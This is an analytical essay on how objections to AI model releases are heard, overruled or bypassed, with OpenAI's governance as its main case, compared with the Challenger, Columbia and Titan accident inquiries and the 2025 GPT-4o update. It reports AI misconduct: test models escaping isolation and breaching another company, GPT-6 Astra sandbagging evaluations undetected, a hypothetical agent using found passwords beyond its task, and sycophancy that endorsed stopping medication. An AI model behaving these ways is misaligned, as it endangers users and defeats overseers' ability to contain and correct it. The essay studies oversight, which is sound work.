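# Overridden and reversed objections as evidence about AI oversight

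## How objections enter the decision to release an AI model

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether to release it, and on what terms. Large developers make this decision after a series of tests and reviews. An *overseer* is a person or body in this process whose job is to judge whether the model should be released at all. An overseer can be a safety team, a review board, an advisory council, a board of directors or an outside evaluator. An *objection* is a statement by an overseer or an engineer, made before a decision takes effect, that the decision should not go ahead or should be changed first.

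Most objections are advice. The *decision owner*, the named person who gives the go-ahead and answers for it, hears them and then decides. A *veto* is stronger because, under the rules, it stops the decision unless the objector withdraws it.

AI companies publish their rules for releasing models in frontier safety frameworks. Twelve developers published one after a 2024 summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary promises but now have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

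OpenAI makes a good main example because it has written down who advises, who decides and who can reverse the decision. The rules are in Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) still refers readers to that appendix. The rules may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

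### From trained model to launch

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: biological and chemical work, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the High threshold for any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. An engineer worried that a model flatters its users has to raise the concern outside the framework.

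Objections can arise while the model is still in training. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that followed. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Doubt therefore favours stopping, which is unusual in this process. However, the teams' power to pause covers one activity on one cluster of computers, not the release of the model.

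The next stage is internal use, when employees start using the model for their own work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation at this point, a test of whether the model behaves as intended that it must pass before staff may use it. Such a test works like a veto as long as nobody can waive it. In November the company extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Senior review bodies "may" examine the result, so the company is not required to consult them.

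Before release, every model covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes through automated tests with preset scores that suggest it has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, so engineers can record their doubts there. Who these staff are came into dispute in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company told TNW it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders in each area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

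Outside experts also test the model. Before the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 of them had access to unfinished versions for several months, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Their findings are advisory, and OpenAI treats expert opinion as one part of the evidence. It promises independent evaluation only where it thinks a release warrants it and "when available and feasible".

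A newer arrangement gives outside assessors more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see. Apollo can publish its conclusions. According to the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the deal but complained that it fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The agreements give the assessors access and a right to publish, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

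All this evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI created the group in the first, beta version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023). The group reads the Capabilities Report alongside a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, what protections there are against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. A finding of insufficient safeguards is the formal, advisory objection in OpenAI's system.

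The group is weak in other ways too. OpenAI asks it to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks. The company's leadership appoints the chair and the members. Members serve one-year terms, so anyone who wants a second term depends on the executives who heard their objections in the first. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that OpenAI did not name the members when it published the current version of the framework. The group makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

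For several years OpenAI also shared a review body with Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Microsoft (2023) dates the processes of this joint Deployment Safety Board to 2021, well before any regulation required one. The two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before first release, their teams prepared detailed files on the risks, and the board used the process on several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a second safety review of each product built on the model. Its account describes the triggers and paperwork but not what happened if the board refused. It is therefore hard to say that the board had a veto, though one chief executive would find it harder to ignore a body with members from two companies.

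Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. Leadership may reject the advisory group's recommendation or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Without that rule, advisers could delay a launch by being slow to give their advice, even though they have no veto.

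Giving one person the release decision makes it clear who answers for a bad release, and a committee that bears none of the consequences of delay might block too much. But this arrangement weakens OpenAI's firmest-sounding commitment. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures reduce that risk. Leadership also decides whether to accept the remaining risk, so it decides whether the rule that is supposed to restrain it applies.

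The chief executive reports to the board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman left the committee then, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under the slightly different wording of the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

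The board's power to stop a launch is the strongest formal power in the process, but it is weaker than a required signature because the launch goes ahead if the directors do nothing. Its usefulness therefore depends on what the directors learn in time. It also depends on the board's authority over the chief executive, which had looked fragile since November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

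When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes its test results and its reasons for the release. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation. The company keeps an internal record of the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. An outsider who reads the launch documents can therefore learn why OpenAI released the model without learning whether the group advised against it.

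### Independent oversight in twelve frameworks

OpenAI is not an outlier. A December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

The assessors found independent oversight "largely absent". The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in any detail (75%), while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, the standard way a company checks that it follows its own rules. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and the assessors could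 not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

The assessors scored documents, so a company with a powerful safety chief but a vague framework would score poorly. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, and they took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. Low scores are unsurprising for a young industry held to the standards of nuclear power. The governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can document who has the power to block a release without the new science that measuring the risk of a new kind of AI may require. A company that copied the best governance practices found among its peers would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, and this gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment.

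### Six fates of an objection

Formal powers show what an overseer may do, but learning what an objection achieves requires following it to its outcome. There are six outcomes to distinguish, and a single hypothetical case can illustrate them all.

A company plans to release a coding agent, a model that does programming jobs by itself, on 1 March. In 4 of every 1,000 test jobs, the agent used passwords it had found in files outside its task. The company's limit is 1 in 1,000. On 20 February, the head of the review group tells the chief executive in writing that the release should wait until the rate is under the limit.

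- *Overruled*: the decision-maker hears the objection and goes ahead regardless. The chief executive reads the memo, replies that a competitor launches next week, and releases the agent on 1 March unchanged.
- *Redefined*: someone describes the objection, or the thing objected to, in a new way so that the objection no longer applies. The company decides to count only the jobs in which the agent changed something with a password. The rate drops to 0.5 in 1,000 and the agent passes, with the same behaviour as before.
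- *Bypassed*: the required review does not take place before the decision, so nobody can object in it. The product team files the agent as a minor update, the test results never reach the review group, and its head learns of the release from the announcement. In this version there is no memo.
- *Reversed*: the objection takes effect at first and someone later undoes it. The chief executive postpones the launch, the sales department complains, and two weeks later the agent goes out with no new tests.
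- *Upheld*: the objection changes the outcome, because the company blocks, delays or alters the release on account of it. Engineers retrain the agent, the rate falls to 0.6 in 1,000 by the original count, and the launch takes place on 10 April.
- *Withdrawn*: the objector takes the objection back before the decision. The head of the group writes on 25 February that the release may proceed.

The labels describe what happened, not whether it was right. The narrower count of password use might be better if the original limit was meant for real damage and the first count included harmless cases. A withdrawal is even harder to judge from outside. The head of the review group may have learned that the passwords were dummies planted by the testers, or may have heard that the group's budget was under discussion, and the note of 25 February would look the same either way. Bypassing leaves the least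 trace, because no objection would be on file.

An objection can also be upheld one month and reversed the next, so its label depends on when one looks. Real cases also tend to be less clear. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model on safety grounds in September 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Jain saying that the model had not quite met the bar for staying within its authorised tasks. It is not public whether it took a reviewer's objection to stop the release or the executives reached the same view unprompted.

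### When models help to build the next one

Objections to a release matter more as AI does more of the work on its own *successor model*, the next one in a developer's line. OpenAI already uses its strongest models to attack the systems that contain its models in training, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported the company's warning that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI research as AI takes over more of it, and could lose practical control. Overseers may also have worse evidence. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. If models write the code, run the tests and monitor each other, a person's approval of the successor may be the last point at which anyone can stop it, and that approval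 means little if the developer would release the model even after a refusal. There may also be less time to refuse. GPT-4o's outside testers had several months for one model, but one sign OpenAI would use to recognise fully automated AI research is a new generation of model about every four weeks, sustained for several months.

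## Engineers overruled before Challenger, Columbia and the Titan submersible

Accident investigators can trace an objection in more detail than outsiders studying an AI company can, because they can question the people involved and read their e-mails. Official inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and of the Titan submersible describe how engineers objected and what their managers did next, in places hour by hour.

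### Challenger and the 53-degree limit

NASA launched Challenger on 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later and all seven people on board died. To investigate, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. It traced the accident to a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster, one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle into space.

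Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, with the secondary ring behind the primary in case the primary leaked. NASA did not fully trust this arrangement, and since December 1982 it had listed the rings among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, had seen hot gas get past the primary ring on earlier flights. The worst case came on a January 1985 flight, when Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any launch up to then. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings blackened like coal along arcs of 110 degrees in one booster and 80 degrees in the other.

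Boisjoly thought the cold explained it. When the booster ignites, the pressure opens a gap in the joint, and the primary ring has to move quickly to close it. Cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. He was fairly confident of a seal in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition and much less confident after that. If the primary ring was late to seal, the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal either.

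On the afternoon of 27 January the engineers learned that the temperature at the launch pad would stay in the low 20s Fahrenheit for about 11 hours and reach only about 26°F (−3°C) by the planned launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told his colleagues in Utah to involve Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering. McDonald wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to make this decision.

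That evening Thiokol held a conference call with NASA staff at the launch site and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Lund recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA then asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his view, and he said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but that he would not launch over the company's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said the rule might force NASA to wait until April to launch.

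They also had technical arguments. Gas had got past a primary ring on a flight at 75°F in October 1985, so cold was not the only cause of leaks. A ring had sealed at 30°F in laboratory tests, although not in a real joint. The coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown was 53°F, but nobody had seen the seal fail at that temperature. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the warm flight had been much smaller. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he could not, and he reminded everyone that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaves when cold.

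Even McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F figure, but he could not understand how the agency could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature for which the motor was qualified. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, since such a large mass of fuel could sit in extreme cold for hours and hardly cool.

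Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the Thiokol group in Utah stayed off the line for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again. Thompson used a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly used photographs of the soot, but they gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without asking the engineers to vote.

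When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. He said the effect of the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. He added that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst flight so far and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects at Marshall, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had already given his view and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide.

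Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection gave the company something close to a veto. Thiokol's managers decided whether to use or drop that veto, and its engineers could only advise them. The managers overruled the engineers, but NASA heard that Thiokol had reconsidered and withdrawn its objection.

Witnesses disagreed about who pushed Thiokol to reconsider. McDonald told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, while Mulloy said the private meeting was Thiokol's own idea. Mason claimed NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

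### The reversed burden of proof

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was safe to fly, but Thiokol's engineers found that they had to show it was unsafe. Lund did not notice the change at the time. He told the Commission, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

This reversal of the burden of proof decided the outcome because almost everyone agreed that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait if the contractor had needed to prove that the launch was safe. Because it had to prove danger instead, NASA's managers could win the argument for launching without showing that the seals would work in the cold.

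The engineers also could hardly have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the morning of the accident. A demonstration that every joint would fail in the cold would therefore have been wrong. Boisjoly was right that the risk had grown, but this did not prove that a joint would fail.

A few hours later, Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carries the crew), ran into the same problem. It worried that ice on the launch tower might break loose and damage the heat shield. Its vice president at the launch site told NASA that Rockwell could not assure it was safe to fly. Under the normal rule that would have counted as an objection, but NASA's managers took it as a caution and went ahead. The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous and declined to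 say that NASA had overridden a recommendation against launch, but it criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

### What the launch officials did not know

At about 11:30 that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the two-hour argument about the O-rings. Reinartz had decided not to take it to a higher level. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level because the launch broke no formal criterion. McDonald was still arguing for a delay and warned both men that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

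Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. He was speaking with hindsight, but the Commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched.

Moore and Aldrich had been missing information for months. In July 1985, after a secondary O-ring showed damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without their knowledge. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed none of the anomaly reports that would have reached Aldrich. On the morning of the launch, an inspection team measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand booster, the one that failed. The team did not report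 the reading because there was no limit on surface temperature.

### Two accounts of the engineers' power

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which Marshall's managers kept serious problems to themselves. If that is the main explanation, the engineers' objection was strong enough to stop the launch but never reached the people in charge, and the remedy would be better reporting.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident and discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, NASA and Thiokol had for years found damage to the O-rings, studied it, judged it acceptable and flown again, and each safe return made the next decision to fly easier. The managers therefore did not simply break the rules that night. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for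 the way a departure from the design gradually becomes what everyone expects.

This would mean that the engineers had lost most of their power well before 27 January. They had taken part in accepting the earlier damage, and one of the charts Boisjoly presented that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly. They had to explain why this flight was different, and they lacked the data to do so. Telling Aldrich might only have led to the same argument at a higher level of management.

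The two accounts partly overlap, because the Commission also described how NASA and Thiokol came to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk. Thomas's testimony supports the view that better reporting would have stopped the launch, but NASA's later history fits Vaughan's account better. NASA adopted many of the Commission's reforms, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), found that old practices, including schedule pressure and too little concern about equipment that did not perform as expected, had returned by the eve of the Columbia disaster. However, NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority the Commission had recommended, so the Commission's reforms were not fully tested.

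### Columbia and the missing photographs

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). When the shuttle returned on 1 February, the damage let hot gas into the wing, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven crew members.

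Engineers noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for such pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

Bob Page, who led the group examining the film, made the first request for images on 17 January to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to obtain them from the military. Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, asked by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing themselves, but he never received an answer. On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, asked NASA's Lambert Austin what it would take to get pictures. Austin telephoned the Defense Department and stressed that he was only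 gathering information, but the department began preparing to help.

Rocha wrote to his managers that afternoon. He was working with the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, and everyone at its meeting had agreed that they needed better pictures. He warned that without them, the team's damage estimates might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

On 22 January NASA told the Defense Department to stop work on the pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had looked for someone with a formal requirement for them and found nobody, but she had not asked the Debris Assessment Team. Ham later told reporters that she had never received a formal request, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). That may well be true, and it shows that an informal request had little effect. NASA's procedures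 provided for an official "Tiger Team" with defined duties in such cases, but nobody had given the Debris Assessment Team that status, so no shuttle manager was responsible for it.

The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, and this time it was circular. They had to show that they needed the pictures, but the pictures were the best way to show how serious the damage might be. Shuttle managers had told one another that the strike was not a safety problem before anyone had analysed it.

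So the engineers had to rely on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had checked against pieces of debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-shield tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.

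For the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, they used a similar method based on tests with ice. Debris striking at more than 15 degrees could break through, according to this method, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the foam would not penetrate because it was lighter than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with that step, but the team never fully explained its assumptions to the managers. The engineers were therefore partly responsible for Ham receiving a more reassuring analysis than the evidence justified.

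Earlier decisions had also made it harder to raise the alarm. When foam from the same part of the tank came off during a flight in October 2002, NASA's control board recorded the loss as an "action" rather than an in-flight anomaly, the more serious category it had always used for such losses. The board had redefined the problem, in the sense set out earlier. Any engineer who now called foam a danger to the flight was contradicting a recent official review.

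Ham had her own doubts about that review. On 21 January she wrote to her superior that the argument for continuing to fly after the October loss "was lousy then and still is". At that morning's meeting, she had said that the strike was not really a factor for the current flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. The investigators inferred that she was thinking about the next flight. If the argument for flying was wrong, NASA would have to delay that launch, which could delay a part of the space station that headquarters wanted in orbit by 19 February 2004. NASA had sent its managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

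The engineers never got far enough to object to Columbia's return, so it is hard to say that managers overruled an objection. The case is closer to a bypassed review, because NASA brought the shuttle home without the inspection that might have produced one. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, who led the investigation, told Congress before the final report that nobody knew whether pictures from such an inspection would have changed the outcome.

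### Titan and the dismissed inspector

OceanGate, a Washington State company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, who was piloting. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable.

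OceanGate's director of marine operations, whose job was to keep crew and passengers safe, had objected more than five years earlier. The Coast Guard does not name him, but The Jerusalem Post and other outlets identify him as David Lochridge. The company asked him to inspect the submersible before its engineers handed it over to his department. On 18 January 2018 he reported 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and wrote that nobody should use the vessel in trials until the company had dealt with them.

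Lochridge met Rush and other managers the next day. He spent two hours arguing for more tests of the hull, and Rush recorded the conversation. OceanGate never responded formally to the report, and on 23 January it dismissed Lochridge. The company wrote in its letter that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull and that termination was the only option.

On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles claims of retaliation against workers who report safety problems. An OSHA investigator e-mailed a Coast Guard officer about the case, but the officer never received the message. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him, among other things, of giving confidential information to OSHA. The investigator saw the lawsuit as a warning sign, but he had a large backlog and never began the investigation. Lochridge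 withdrew his complaint in December because of the strain on him and his wife. He had formally withdrawn his objection without changing his mind about the submersible.

The Coast Guard considers this a missed opportunity. It suggests that OceanGate might have complied with the regulations or given up its plans for the Titanic if the agencies had acted. Canada's investigators also found gaps between government bodies. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) recommends that the country's transport department share information with other departments that deal with such vessels.

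Lochridge's warning does not match the accident exactly. He had inspected Titan's first hull, but the one that imploded was a replacement built after he left OceanGate. The company also met part of his concern in June 2018, when it lowered the first hull to 4,000 metres with nobody inside. But it never had anyone work out how many dives a hull could survive, and in May 2019, less than a year after that test, a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the first hull.

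Another objection had helped reveal that crack. In the spring of 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic because the hull seemed to flex too much and its sensors were giving warnings. Rush scheduled more test dives instead, and the pilot discovered the crack during a check before one of them. The objection was upheld and may have saved lives that summer. OceanGate dismissed the director in July. According to the director, Rush said that board members blamed him for not knowing the hull was unsound, and that one of the two men had to go.

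Rush insisted on carbon fibre for the replacement hull as well. When an engineering consultancy asked how the company would deal with wear from repeated dives, OceanGate answered that microphones in the hull would detect damage as it happened. This again reversed the burden of proof, because the hull counted as sound until the sensors showed otherwise. The sensors were also a poor safeguard, since three of the eight recorded nothing during dives 75 to 83 and Rush had refused to let the engineers add an audible alarm. OceanGate never ended a dive because of a sensor warning. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) also found that the company had analysed the sensor data wrongly.

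OceanGate's manual allowed a mission director to cancel any dive, and three serious safety problems, or "strikes", were supposed to cancel one automatically. The Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled under this system. The mission director reported to Rush, who ran the company and was also the main pilot and, in practice, the safety officer. The director therefore could not enforce the veto against him. On a dive to the Titanic in July 2021, the mission director repeatedly told Rush to drop a tray of weights so that the submersible could rise. Rush refused because there was no spare tray, and proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until the emergency weights released themselves. The crew eventually got the weights off without losing the tray.

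### What the three cases have in common

In each case the people who wanted to stop had asked for better evidence and not received it. Boisjoly had spent months trying to get data on cold rubber, Rocha asked for photographs, and Lochridge wanted more tests of the hull. Their managers controlled the time, money or access needed to get that evidence, and went ahead partly because the case for stopping was incomplete. Overseers are in a very weak position if they have to prove danger but cannot order tests.

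The cases differ most in what the decision-makers knew. The officials who launched Challenger had not heard of Thiokol's objection, so a rule requiring Mulloy to report it might have saved the crew. Ham knew about the foam but not how badly the engineers wanted pictures, and it would have helped if Rocha could have contacted her directly. Rush had Lochridge's report and had heard his arguments for two hours, so better communication would have changed nothing at OceanGate. Only someone with power over Rush could have stopped the dives.

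All three cases are famous because people died, so they cannot show how often overruled engineers are right. If Challenger's O-rings had held, few people would have heard of Boisjoly's objection. On the morning NASA launched Challenger over the doubts of Thiokol's engineers, it also went ahead despite Rockwell's warning about ice, and the ice played no part in the accident. Foam from the part of the tank that shed it on Columbia's last flight came off on at least seven of the 72 missions with usable pictures, according to the Columbia findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, and only one of those shuttles was lost.

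## AI products launched over the warnings of testers and reviewers

A software company can withdraw a bad release within days, an option NASA and OceanGate never had. People who want to launch can therefore argue that users will find the faults and engineers will fix them. That argument makes warnings easier to set aside, especially vague ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT began to flatter people absurdly. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pursuing a user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

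OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

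The update then did generally well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged it. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare the results, people seemed to like the update.

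The doubts came from "vibe checks", OpenAI's informal name for having experienced staff spend time talking to the model before launch. Some of these testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered whether these subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good numbers, and decided to launch.

Who made that decision is not public. OpenAI's account uses only the word "we". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but did not report that he gave the final approval. The four former US government technologists behind the Georgetown Law brief were still asking in July 2025 who had authorised the release.

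### Why the hunch lost to the numbers

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by checking whether users approved. A model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well on that test, so the A/B result was poor evidence that nothing was wrong. The testers' impression was more valuable than it looked because they were judging the model by something other than its popularity.

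But "slightly off" is hard to act on. Managers can compare a score with last month's or with a threshold, but they can't judge from a feeling how serious the problem is or what the engineers should change. Boisjoly had the same difficulty before the Challenger launch, when NASA asked him for numbers. OpenAI could have had a number for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, while OpenAI's was still in progress.

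OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the numbers. Four employees told the Times that users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The rate of return had become an important measure of success at the company, so the effect of the flattery looked like an improvement.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was defensible at the time. People who work on a chatbot's personality will often dislike a change in its tone, and a company that held back every update somebody found odd would release very little. Managers needed a record of how often the testers' earlier hunches had been right, but OpenAI's account gives no such figures. Without them, the managers were weighing measurements against an opinion of unknown reliability, so their choice of the measurements is not surprising.

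### Whether anyone had objected

As OpenAI describes them, the testers' remarks barely count as an objection, because a tester who says "it feels off" hasn't said what should happen to the release. OpenAI also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a firmer account. The member told them the team had said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy.

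Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but never recorded it as a test finding. That would resemble the engineers' informal requests for photographs of Columbia's wing. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* slightly overstates the case in reporting that management overrode the team's concerns, because neither account describes anyone asking for a delay. Still, OpenAI considered the testers' remarks a possible reason to withhold the update and released it anyway, so the remarks count as a weak objection that OpenAI overruled.

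By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But the late-March version it restored was sycophantic too. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

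OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. According to The Decoder, a California judge had by then ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing involving ChatGPT users. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the harm people attribute to GPT-4o over two years.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests look good. Under that promise, managers can no longer dismiss a hunch merely because it is not a number. But the promise does not specify whose hunches count or how many testers must share one, and the company still decides how much weight to give them. OpenAI has since held back a model, GPT-6.1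 Astra, over its behaviour, but that model had missed a standard the company had set, which is easier to act on than a hunch.

### Microsoft and the warning from its supplier

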